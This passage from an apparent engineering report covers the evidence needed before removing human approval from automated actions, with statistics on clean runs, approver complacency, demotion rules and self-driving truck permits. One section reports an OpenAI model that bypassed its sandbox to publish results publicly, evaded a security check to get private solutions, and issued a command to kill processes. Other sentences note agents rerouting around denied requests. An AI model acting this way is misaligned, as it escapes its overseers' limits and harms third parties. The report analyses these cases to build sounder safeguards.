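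*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate on safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent", and nobody has settled who would enforce them. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders later proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit, but left enforcement open. They want the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. A restart program doesn't become harder to monitor as it improves, so its owners can repeat the same monitoring test after each change. A frontier developer may have to rebuild the monitoring part of its safety argument for every new model.

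## Evidence needed to remove human approval

The owners of an automated action may have a convincing argument for it without knowing how often it will go wrong in live use. They gather evidence about this as the action moves through the stages of autonomy, and each stage tests only part of the safety case.

### What each stage can reveal

In the restart example, the observe stage tests the trigger but not the restart, because no restart takes place. The approve stage tests real restarts, but only those a person has approved.

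| Source of evidence | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Observe stage | Whether the trigger fires in the right cases | The effect of acting |
| Propose stage | Whether engineers agree with the action, and what it does when they carry it out | The software's own commands, permissions and timing |
| Approve stage | The software's execution of the action, and its effect | Actions the approver refused; immediate or simultaneous action |
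| Limited unsupervised trial | Actions that nobody has filtered | Conditions that did not occur during the trial |
| Drill | The reversal procedure, the emergency stop and the limits | Whether the practice environment resembles the live one |

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more autonomy, distinguishes two kinds of trial. In staged mode, the workflow only shows the changes it would make, which is usually enough if the main risk is poor judgement. In a shadow evaluation, it makes the changes on a safe target outside production, which also tests its permissions and whether simultaneous runs interfere with each other. GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the workflow makes it rather than reconstruct it from logs. They should also record whether a person or a program made each later correction, since not every edit is reliable evidence of a mistake.

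Zhao and colleagues use the similar term "shadow mode" for software that follows live incidents but cannot change anything. Their ladder of evaluations starts with recorded data, replays of past incidents and sandboxes (isolated test environments), then moves to shadow mode, and then to a canary, a live trial of narrow, reversible actions. Claims must not go beyond what the highest rung tested can support, so six months in shadow mode cannot support a claim that the restarts are harmless.

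Many restarts may succeed without anyone using the reversal procedure or the emergency stop, so the owners have to test both deliberately. When the mechanism follows a fixed rule, repeating the same drill adds little evidence. The owners learn more by varying the conditions, for instance by stopping the software halfway through a restart, or at 3 a.m. with only the engineer on duty to respond.

### The handbook's thresholds

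The *Auto-Remediation Risk Register* requires an action class to spend 30 days in alert-only operation, while engineers confirm in writing that the alerts identify the right fault. It then spends 60 days at Tier 2, where people approve each action. To reach Tier 1, it needs an approval rate above 95% and no approvals later judged incorrect. The register separately requires at least 30 days of trial runs in the live network without a false positive. The owner of the automation programme and the operations lead must both agree to the final step.

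The register does not set a minimum number of cases. In the restart example, the trigger fired 240 times in twelve weeks across 1,000 servers. At that rate, the 1,000 servers would produce about 171 proposed restarts in 60 days, while a company with a single five-server cluster would see about one. If an engineer approves that one restart and it works, the approval rate is 100% and the class meets the condition.

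Even 20 approvals out of 20 are weak evidence. If the true approval rate were 86%, a run of 20 approvals would still happen about one time in 20, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that the rate is at least about 86%. To show a rate of at least 95% at the same confidence, the owners need 59 approvals without a refusal.

The handbook gives no reason for its 95% threshold. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how to evaluate and operate AI programming tools, Jarmak (2026) found a similar cutoff in a practitioner's article that reported no measurements to support it. Under the 95% threshold, an action class passes even if people have to stop one action in 25, and after promotion nobody will be there to stop such actions.

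### How many clean runs?

Suppose each action fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The owners want a run so long that software with a failure rate of *p* would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up. The table compares a frequent action with a rare one.

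| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed | Time at 20 actions a week | Time at four actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 4 days | 3 years |
| 5% | 59 | 3 weeks | 15 years |
| 1% | 299 | 15 weeks | 75 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.9 years | 749 years |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses this formula to argue against the common practice of promoting an action after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Taneja and Weber's company, Pheo, makes a program that checks an AI agent's commands before they run and counts approvals separately for each kind of command on each resource.

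Taneja and Weber object that ten trials without a failure cannot distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. They stress that the chance of the next action failing is lower than a quarter. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, it is one in twelve, or about 8%.

A failure rate that sounds low for one action can be unacceptable over many. If the owners accept a rate of 0.5%, they need 598 clean runs to establish it. Taneja and Weber calculate that 1,000 later actions at that rate would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. Keeping the chance of any failure in 1,000 actions down to 5% would require a rate of about 0.005%, which takes more than 58,000 clean runs to establish. If the owners cannot accept a particular harm even once, they have to rely on enforced limits, because no realistic record of approvals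 could rule it out.

Testing more action classes increases the chance that some will pass wrongly. According to Taneja and Weber, owners who promote 100 classes at 95% confidence should expect about five to pass wrongly if every class fails at exactly the highest rate the owners tolerate. If most classes are much safer, there will be fewer such errors.

Pheo's program resets the count to zero after each refusal, which gives the software an unlimited number of attempts. Software that fails 5% of the time will eventually get 59 approvals in a row, after about 392 cases on average. The 95% confidence applies only if the owners fixed the trial's length in advance. They can also plan a trial that allows one failure, since 93 cases with at most one failure exclude a 5% failure rate just as 59 cases with none do.

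### What an approval record measures

If the owners conclude from 299 clean approvals that fewer than 1% of unsupervised restarts will fail, they are assuming that reviewers catch errors, that the restarts were independent trials, and that later cases will resemble earlier ones. They are also assuming that the system will stay the same and that the software behaves the same way without supervision.

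The assumption about reviewers is a problem whether or not it is true. An approval is a sign of quality only if the approver would have refused a bad proposal, but an approver who refuses bad proposals also keeps failures out of the record of results. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, if the approver accepts every correct one.

| | Approver catches 90% of errors | Approver catches 10% of errors |
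|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals refused | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong actions carried out | 5 | 45 |
| Approval rate | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Failure rate of approved actions | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Failure rate without approval | 5% | 5% |

The careless approver produces a higher approval rate than the careful one. Both rates exceed the handbook's 95%, so the class leaves Tier 2 unless someone later discovers the wrong approvals. Actions approved by the careful approver look almost ten times as safe as unsupervised actions would be.

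Taneja and Weber acknowledge this gap and know of no way to close it from the approval record alone. The owners can narrow it by having an engineer who did not make the original decision judge whether each refused action would have done harm. If they add the refused actions judged harmful to the failures among approved actions, both columns give 50 failures in 1,000, provided the engineer judges every case correctly. These judgments are still opinions, because nobody carried out the refused actions.

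A high approval rate can also hide errors that reviewers correct before approving. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the software would repeat the error every time it acted alone. The owners should therefore count approvals without changes separately and record each change, since correcting punctuation matters much less than correcting the target of a command.

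Jarmak also warns against leaving out proposals that people rejected, abandoned or allowed to time out. In the restart example, a busy server may recover while its restart is waiting for approval, and the proposal lapses. A log of completed restarts would not include this case, but without the approval step, the software would have restarted the server immediately. The wait therefore filters out some false positives, and the owners would need to build a similar delay into the trigger before removing the approval step.

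*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, notes that AI agents are designed to look for another way to complete a task after someone denies a request. If the agent then gets the same result with a different command, the log may contain one refusal and one success. The owners should link the two entries and check whether the reviewer objected to the command or to its purpose.

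Each action class also needs its own record. Jarmak points out that hundreds of clean service restarts don't show whether the same software can replace passwords and keys safely. If people approve all of 950 restarts but only 30 of 50 changes to a database's structure, the combined approval rate is 98%, while the rate for the database changes is 60%. The owners should also keep the counts behind each percentage. Nine approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but at 95% confidence the first supports a rate of at least about 61% and the second at least about 84%.

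### How closely people check

People tend to check an automated system less carefully when it is usually right, which researchers call automation complacency. Data on AI coding agents, which ask for permission many times a day, suggest that it is common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%, which would pass the handbook's threshold.

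Most of those requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

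Anthropic used the study to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so engineers responsible for a live system might do better. The low stakes cannot explain the drop during a session, because they stayed the same throughout. However, people who click through quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request.

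The results also support a different argument for removing approval, which is that it adds little to a good automatic check. The classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A team can make the same comparison for its own checks before deciding whether human approval is worth the time.

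Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

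Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes do not necessarily review its actions closely before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%).

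In a survey of developers, those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review actions less closely. Approval records may therefore be least reliable for the agents that their owners are most inclined to promote. Only 20% of the developers reported logging or auditing agent actions, so many would have no record to base a promotion on. The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, and it cannot show what caused these differences.

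The design of the approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

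Jarmak describes research on how to make people check AI answers more carefully. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or mistakes cost more. In another experiment, with 199 participants, requiring people to make a deliberate judgement reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants most disliked the versions that worked best. Most of this research predates AI agents that work alone for hours, so it is unknown how much these methods would help people check such agents' work.

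In the restart example, the owners could require the approver to get the number of working servers from the cluster itself and enter it before seeing the software's count. They can also test approvers with proposals that contain known errors, as they would test the people who review completed repairs, provided the gateway will not carry out these proposals. If approvers accept most of them, the approval rate is not useful evidence of the software's quality.

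### From approved to unsupervised actions

The clean-run formula applies only to independent trials, but repairs often come in groups. Suppose 59 servers hung because of three faulty drivers, and all restarts for the same driver succeed or fail together. The 59 clean restarts then count as only three trials, too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 63%. Taneja and Weber therefore treat their thresholds as minimums. The owners should record the cause of each hang and count separate causes as well as restarts.

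Later cases may also differ from those in the record. A record of sixty summer days will not include the traffic of a shop's busiest week in December. Engineers may have refused every restart during busy hours, in which case the approved restarts all took place when the cluster had spare capacity. The owners could limit the first promotion to the hours and traffic levels the record covers, and keep requiring approval outside them.

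The record also applies to a particular version of the software, so each entry should include the versions of the program, its settings and any language model it uses.

Software can behave differently without supervision even if nobody intended it to. A program that asks for approval may run under the engineer's login, while the unsupervised version uses an account with different permissions. Waiting for approval also spaces out actions, which may hide a fault that appears only when two restarts begin together. An AI agent's instructions may reveal whether a person will check its work. Zhao and colleagues note the related risk that agents may recognise the conventions of a benchmark. One precaution is to give the agent the same instructions at both stages and have the gateway select which requests go to a person.

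The gateway can then run a small trial by letting a random tenth of the requests through without approval, but only in clusters where a wrong restart would do little harm. Out of 600 requests, about 60 would run without approval, enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% if none fails and the trials are independent. The random choice matters because engineers would probably pick the easy cases. Unlike the approval record, this trial directly measures the results of actions that nobody has reviewed.

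### Actions too rare to count

Moving all traffic out of a data centre may be necessary four times a year. At that rate, ruling out a failure rate of 5% would take 15 years, and the system would change many times before then. Jarmak accepts that some actions can never qualify for more autonomy on their own record, even if every result so far has been good. Other evidence can replace part of the missing record.

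Replay tests the software's decisions on past incidents. If it makes the right choice in each of 30 recorded evacuations, the owners can rule out an error rate above about 10% for similar incidents. But replay cannot show what would have happened if the software had chosen differently from the engineers. Zhao and colleagues add that incident records over-represent faults that people detected and documented.

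A simulation can show the consequences of a choice, within the limits of its model. *Safe-SDL* (2026) applies this to laboratories where AI plans chemical experiments and robots carry them out. The system tests each operation on a digital twin, a simulation of the real equipment, before the robots perform it. In one example, the AI planned to add a catalyst all at once, and the simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300°C. The system rejected the plan, and the AI proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

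The prediction depends on knowing how much heat the reaction releases, so *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions for new reactions. Predictions about computer networks also depend on accurate information about the system. If the simulation leaves out a login service that every site depends on, the real evacuation may fail even after a thousand simulated ones have succeeded.

Tighter limits reduce the evidence the owners need. Suppose a failure wastes 200 hours of work and the owners accept a failure rate of 0.5%, which is an average loss of one hour per action. If a limit caps the loss from a failure at 20 hours, they can accept a rate of 5% for the same average loss. They then need 59 clean runs instead of 598.

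Sometimes the owners can also divide a rare action into common ones. For example, software that regularly moves 1% of a data centre's traffic soon builds up a record of small, reversible moves. A full evacuation could then be a series of these moves, with a check after each. The small moves would not show whether the other sites can carry the entire load, so the owners would still need a separate capacity test.

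Some actions should always require human approval. Taneja and Weber exclude 13 of their 33 kinds of action from promotion, including deleting code repositories and changing secrets, because "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable". Jarmak likewise recommends always requiring approval where the possible harm is greater than the record could justify.

Approval may also work better for rare actions, because people have less chance to approve them out of habit. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections were probably matters of preference. Anthropic's testers also missed more than four out of five dangerous commands, even early in a session. An approver for a rare deletion therefore needs enough time and a specific task, such as naming the backup that would replace the data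 and finding out when someone last restored it.

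## When a promotion is withdrawn or never granted

The evidence for removing human approval can suddenly stop applying, for instance when a supplier replaces a language model or a new type of server joins the cluster. The owners then have to restore some human supervision, and how much depends on whether the doubt concerns one request, one action class or all of the software. The table shows a reasonable division of authority for the restart example.

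| Measure | What it covers | Who can order it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary downgrade | One request | The control system, by a fixed rule | A person approves or refuses the request |
| Demotion | One action class | The control system or any engineer on duty | The owners promote the class again on new evidence |
| Suspension | Everything the software does | Any engineer on duty | The head of the team restores it after engineers find the cause |
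| Permanent bar | One action class, whatever its record | The owner of the automation programme | The owner and the head of security lift it jointly |

The handbook is unclear about who approves demotions. The *Auto-Remediation Risk Register* specifies who must approve each promotion and each move into or out of Tier 4, but not who must approve a move from Tier 1 down to Tier 2 or 3. Its general rule is that the programme owner should approve changes of tier. Read literally, that rule requires an engineer who sees a wrong repair at 3 a.m. to get the programme owner's approval before demoting the action.

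Demoting a system should require less authority than promoting it, because an unnecessary demotion usually does less harm than a late one. In the restart example, the system restarts about 20 servers a week, and about 17 of those restarts are warranted. If an engineer takes ten minutes to approve each one, a week of unnecessary demotion delays the warranted restarts by about three hours in total, during which clusters are one spare server short. If the gateway's count of working servers has become unreliable, demoting the system a week late allows about 20 more restarts, each of which could stop a cluster.

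This reasoning is weaker for actions that have to be fast. If a security team demotes the software that isolates infected computers, an attack can spread while the software waits for an analyst's approval. An attacker might even trigger false alarms to get the software demoted. For such actions, the owners should decide in advance who will take over and how quickly.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) deliberately make promotion harder than demotion. An agent's skill moves up only if people corrected a smaller share of its outputs than three review periods earlier, that share is below a fixed ceiling, and a person has recorded an authorisation. Demotion is automatic when the share of corrected outputs passes a limit or the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain its level, the skill must meet every promotion condition again, including a new authorisation.

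Taken literally, the first condition would block a skill that never needed correction, because its number of corrections could not fall below zero. The demotion rule has a more serious weakness. Once an agent works alone, people intervene only in exceptional cases, so they make few corrections even if the agent gets worse. The rule therefore works only if someone keeps reviewing a sample of the agent's outputs.

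### Events that cancel earlier evidence

The register requires an immediate review and demotion when the software makes a wrong repair. That is too strict for the restart example. The owners accepted a precision of 85%, so they expect three of the 20 restarts in a typical week to be unwarranted. The chance of a week without any is about 4%, so they would have to demote the class almost every week for errors they had already accepted.

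Expected errors and errors that contradict the safety case need separate rules. If the software ever takes a cluster below four working servers, it should be demoted at once, because the limit meant to prevent this has failed. Ordinary false positives should lead to demotion only when they become unusually frequent. At 85% precision, eight or more false positives in a week of 20 restarts would happen by chance about once in three years, so a week like that probably means something has changed.

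Jarmak recommends attaching delayed outcomes to the original decision, since failures discovered after the review period would otherwise count as successes. If engineers find in May that several restarts in March damaged data, the owners should recalculate the record they used to justify a promotion in April.

New equipment can invalidate the evidence for a promotion before any error occurs. For example, servers from another manufacturer might produce console messages with different wording. The owners could keep the system at the unsupervised stage on the old servers and start it at the observe stage on the new ones.

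Losing a sensor can make an automated system appear to improve. If half the servers stop sending console readings, the trigger fires less often and causes fewer wrong restarts. Zhao and colleagues recommend that when the coverage of its monitoring data changes, the software return to shadow mode until replays and a small live trial have re-established the evidence.

They also recommend watching how often people override the software. A rise in overrides can have several causes, so it is a good reason to demote the software first and investigate afterwards. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes of a similar decline in quality: the experts have changed how they work, the agent has become worse, or the standard for judging it has changed.

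The right response depends on the cause. If engineers now move traffic away before every restart, the software needs a new rule. If the software has become worse, the owners should restore the previous version and review it more closely. If a new team leader counts every restart in office hours as a mistake, the owners have to recalculate the old figures by that standard before comparing them with the new ones. A change of approvers can also weaken the record because, as Jarmak points out, one reviewer's decisions reflect the reviewer as well as the software.

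### A model update, entry by entry

The restart example uses a fixed rule, but suppose a language model reads the console output and decides whether a server has hung. The gateway still checks every request. The supplier then replaces the model.

| Entry | What survives | What the owners have to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition | The hard stops and every reading the gateway takes itself | The model's diagnosis, by replaying the 60 past hangs |
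| False positives | The break-even precision of 5% | The measured precision, starting again at the observe stage |
| Worst-case impact | The limits on restarts | Whether every request from the new model still goes through the gateway |
| Reversal procedure | The rehearsed replacement of a server | Nothing, unless the model takes part in the procedure |
| Self-monitoring | The heartbeat and the confirmation from the other servers | The daily simulated hang, and any check that relies on the same model |

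The limits carry over to a successor model because the gateway enforces them regardless of the model's output. Precision is weak evidence about the successor because it is an average over the requests that the earlier model sent.

At 20 restarts a week, rebuilding a live record long enough to exclude a 5% failure rate takes about three weeks, so with monthly updates the software would run unsupervised for only about one week in four. The owners can avoid most of this interruption if the supplier keeps the old model available, so that it continues to make the decisions while the new one runs beside it at the observe stage.

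An update can also weaken a second model that checks the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, measures this with the ratio

*ρ* = *P*(escape) ÷ (*P*(error) × *P*(miss)).

*P*(error) is the share of decisions the first model gets wrong. *P*(miss) is the share of independently planted errors the checker misses, and *P*(escape) is the share of all decisions that are wrong and still pass the checker. A ratio of 1 between *P*(escape) and *P*(error) × *P*(miss) means that the two models fail independently.

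Suppose the old model is wrong in 5% of cases and the checker misses 10% of errors, whether they come from the old model or elsewhere. Then 0.5% of decisions are wrong and pass the checker, and *ρ* is 1. The new model is wrong in only 3% of cases, but it belongs to the same family as the checker, which misses 40% of the new model's errors. Now 1.2% of decisions are wrong and pass, and *ρ* is 4. More than twice as many errors reach the live system, even though the new model makes fewer.

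Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever either model changes and having a person decide whether to replace a model. The article reports no experiment of its own. Its central claim, that models with a common origin fail together when they write, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis.

### Habits that cover a defined set of cases

In *Making Agents More Consistent* (September 2026), Weber and Taneja propose letting owners withdraw part of a promotion and keep the rest. They start from the problem that agents often handle the same task differently each time. When they ran 42 tasks three times each, the answers disagreed on 38% to 74% of the tasks, depending on the model.

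In this design, an agent turns a solution it has used repeatedly into a faster and more predictable version, ideally a script, called a habit. Each habit covers a defined set of cases, and a guard checks whether a new case belongs to it. If it does, the script runs. Otherwise the agent reasons through the case as before. Before each promotion, the system checks that the older method still runs, so that the agent can return to it. A person then examines how the script differs from that method before authorising the promotion.

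The owners or the system withdraw a promotion by narrowing the set of cases it covers. In the restart example, a script might handle soft lockups on three kernel versions. If it misreads one version's messages, the owners remove that version from the set and the script keeps handling the other two. Narrowing the set doesn't require authorisation or rebuilding the system.

Cases outside the set return to the agent's own reasoning, which doesn't necessarily involve a person. The agent may adapt better than the script but is less consistent. For a safety case, the change therefore counts as a demotion only if those cases also need approval.

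The design depends heavily on the guard. In a test of turning questions into database queries, the guard accepted 39 rephrased questions and answered one wrongly (2.6%). It also accepted 50 questions from a set written to lie near the limits of its scripts, and answered 13 of them wrongly (26%). In nine of the 13, it chose the right script but supplied a wrong value. With a restart script, the same kind of error would restart the wrong server. The main test for admitting new habits could not detect 11 of the 13 errors, because it compares the steps and the types of values but not the values themselves.

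Weber and Taneja also found that a new promotion can invalidate the evidence for an earlier one. When the collection held at least 20 scripts and one of them resembled a question that none could answer, the guard wrongly accepted 18.8% of such questions. Neither condition alone produced any wrong acceptances. The design does not repeat the admission tests for existing scripts when a similar one is added. Nobody has yet tested the whole system in production.

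### Permanent bars

The register's Tier 4 excludes some actions from automation, however well engineers understand the fault. Some of the reasons are legal. According to the template, European and British financial rules require a person to authorise every firewall change. A good record could not remove such a requirement, but the template does not cite the exact provision, so a company would have to check it.

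Other reasons for exclusion can stop applying. The register excludes firmware upgrades because nobody can reverse them, but some equipment may keep the old firmware and return to it if the new version fails. It excludes changes to routing policy because of their wide effect, but engineers might limit that effect by changing one site at a time. The owners should therefore record the reason for each exclusion and reconsider the exclusion if the reason no longer applies.

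The list also conflicts with another part of the register. The list bars every configuration change on devices at the edge of the network, but the other part allows software to correct drift without approval, and the hard stops for that action do not exclude those devices.

Ghanem reserves different decisions for people, including whether to change the specification or the software's limits and whether to accept the remaining risk. If the software could raise its own restart limit, the worst-case entry would be worthless, however reliable its restarts had been.

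Barring a system from an action also requires enforcement. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold certain decisions for a person, but an audit found scripts that carried on when a required component was missing. It is safer to withhold the permissions the software would need to take a barred action.

### When the approver is worse than the automation

Keeping human approval may seem pointless if people catch fewer errors than the software's own checks, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. Jarmak cites Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally cannot perform the tasks these policies assign them.

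One reply is that somebody has to be accountable. Ghanem argues that current rules require a named person or organisation to answer for a system's risks, and that people must also decide what the system is for and be able to stop it. This is a good argument for giving a system an owner, but Ghanem accepts that none of these functions requires a person to approve individual actions. Jarmak adds that naming an approver who cannot see the evidence or stop the action makes a decision look legitimate without reducing its risk.

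The damage from rare errors is a better argument for approval. The owners are comparing automation alone with automation plus a second check, so even a poor approver can be worthwhile. Suppose software deletes the wrong database once in 1,000 deletions, each mistake loses 100,000 hours of work, and an approver catches 14% of the mistakes, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Approval then saves an average of 14 hours per deletion, much more than the half hour it might take. By contrast, 15% of restarts are unwarranted, but each of those wastes only three minutes of spare capacity. The same approver would save about four seconds per restart and spend 30 seconds reviewing it.

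On these figures, approving deletions stops being worthwhile only if the software errs less than once in 28,000 deletions. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 84,000 deletions without an error. The calculation assumes that the approver catches errors the automatic checks miss. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the commands that its classifier missed. At that rate, approval would still save about five hours per deletion.

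### OpenAI's pause and restoration

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended a model built to work alone for long periods and later restored limited access. During limited, monitored internal use, the model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, it had instructions to report a result only on the company's chat system, but it bypassed its test environment's restrictions and published the result on a public site. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

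OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, gave users a clearer view of the model's actions, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable by itself. If the monitor detects an attempt to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

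| Part of a safety case | What the account contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition | The kind of behaviour that makes the monitor pause a session | The threshold for pausing a session, or for another suspension |
| False positives | An acknowledgement of unnecessary interruptions | Their rate |
| Worst-case impact | Limited access | A bound on what the model could do |
| Reversal procedure | The ability to pause the model and withdraw access | A way to repair harm outside the company |
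| Self-monitoring | The new monitor and the replay test | The number of cases, the share missed, and what happens if the monitor fails |

The account also omits who approved the restoration and what standard the replay had to meet, though OpenAI may have internal records of both. The replay was a sensible regression test, but it used situations the company already knew about, and the model may not have attempted the same action each time.

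One of the misses classed as low-severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before running. In a worst-case entry, the owners would have to count what the command could have done.

The published result shows why the missing reversal procedure matters. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants in the competition had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

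The first incident also shows that enforced limits do not always hold when the model changes. According to OpenAI, earlier models gave up when they met the restrictions, but this one searched for an hour and found a weakness. The older models had stayed within the limits partly because they were less persistent. Owners should therefore retest a limit when a new model is more capable or more persistent than the last.

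In August, OpenAI paused a wider range of work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume. Many stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments. This is closer to promoting one action class at a time, since a workload that met the new standard could restart without waiting for the rest.

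## Removing the supervisor from road vehicles and data-centre cooling

A wrong restart leaves a cluster without spare capacity for three minutes, and if the software does nothing, four servers keep working. A truck, by contrast, can permanently injure people, and its software can't safely do nothing at 65 miles an hour. A data centre begins to overheat if its cooling stops. Companies have nevertheless removed the human supervisor from road vehicles and data-centre cooling, and their experience shows which parts of the method still work when mistakes have physical consequences.

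### What a vehicle safety case covers

Developers of self-driving vehicles begin road tests with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. This arrangement falls between the approve and unsupervised stages. The vehicle acts without prior approval, but until the developer removes the safety driver, that person can correct it within a second or two.

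Most standards for whole vehicles call for some form of safety case, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020). The case starts by defining the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the vehicle may drive itself. A case for motorway driving in dry daylight provides little evidence that the vehicle is safe on a city street at night. The developers then look for hazards under the defined conditions, including those that arise when every component works but the software misinterprets what is happening.

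Test evidence comes from simulations, closed tracks and public roads. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how the German research project Pegasus treated its entire framework of tests and simulations as a source of evidence for a safety argument.

The same paper describes how UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, keeps the safety case current by attaching safety performance indicators to its parts. For example, if a case claims that the vehicle keeps track of nearby pedestrians, the indicator could be how many times per 1,000 miles it loses track of someone within ten metres. If the number exceeds its limit, the developers know which claim has failed, even if nobody has been hurt.

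The five-part form suits only some of this work. Ordinary driving is a continuous stream of small decisions with no separate trigger for each, so developers need the broader analysis in the York guidance. But a vehicle also has distinct emergency actions, such as braking hard, stopping in its lane or pulling over. Each has a trigger, a worst case and a way to fail, so developers can examine it as an action class.

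### California's staged permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which requires permits for self-driving vehicles, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The new rules open the state's roads to autonomous vehicles above 10,000 pounds, which the earlier rules excluded. Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks* gives the mileage for each stage.

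| Stage | Who supervises | Test miles, light vehicles | Test miles, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A person behind the wheel | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the driver's seat; remote staff | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Commercial deployment | Remote staff | None | None |

FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that each stage also requires a comprehensive safety case and that 100,000 of the truck miles must be driven in California. It does not make clear whether a truck developer needs 500,000 miles in total or at each stage. Truck News and Infobae's *California autorizó las pruebas y el despliegue comercial de camiones autónomos* (2026) apply the figure to each stage, which would mean a million miles before deployment.

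The rules also allow partial demotion. According to Infobae, the DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, hours or routes in response to a risk, and trucks carrying hazardous materials or oversized loads are excluded. Companies must report system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking. These events are far more common than injuries, so they can reveal deterioration much earlier.

Other provisions deal with vehicles that stop in the wrong place. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* explains that emergency officials can send an electronic order to clear an area, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. The company must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Digital Policy Alert dates the emergency-response provisions to 1 July 2026. Under the two-minute order, a vehicle may have to start moving at an accident scene, so developers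 need a dependable check that nobody is in front of it or underneath.

The DMV has since issued its first truck-testing permits, to Aurora and Kodiak. Dnistran notes in *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California* that these tests still require a safety driver. The trucks must also avoid roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between destinations.

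The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued the DMV days earlier to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The DMV still issued the permits, and there appears to have been no ruling by early October. A lawyer interviewed by FreightWaves described the stages as "crawl, walk, run" and contrasted them with the less prescriptive rules in at least 26 other states.

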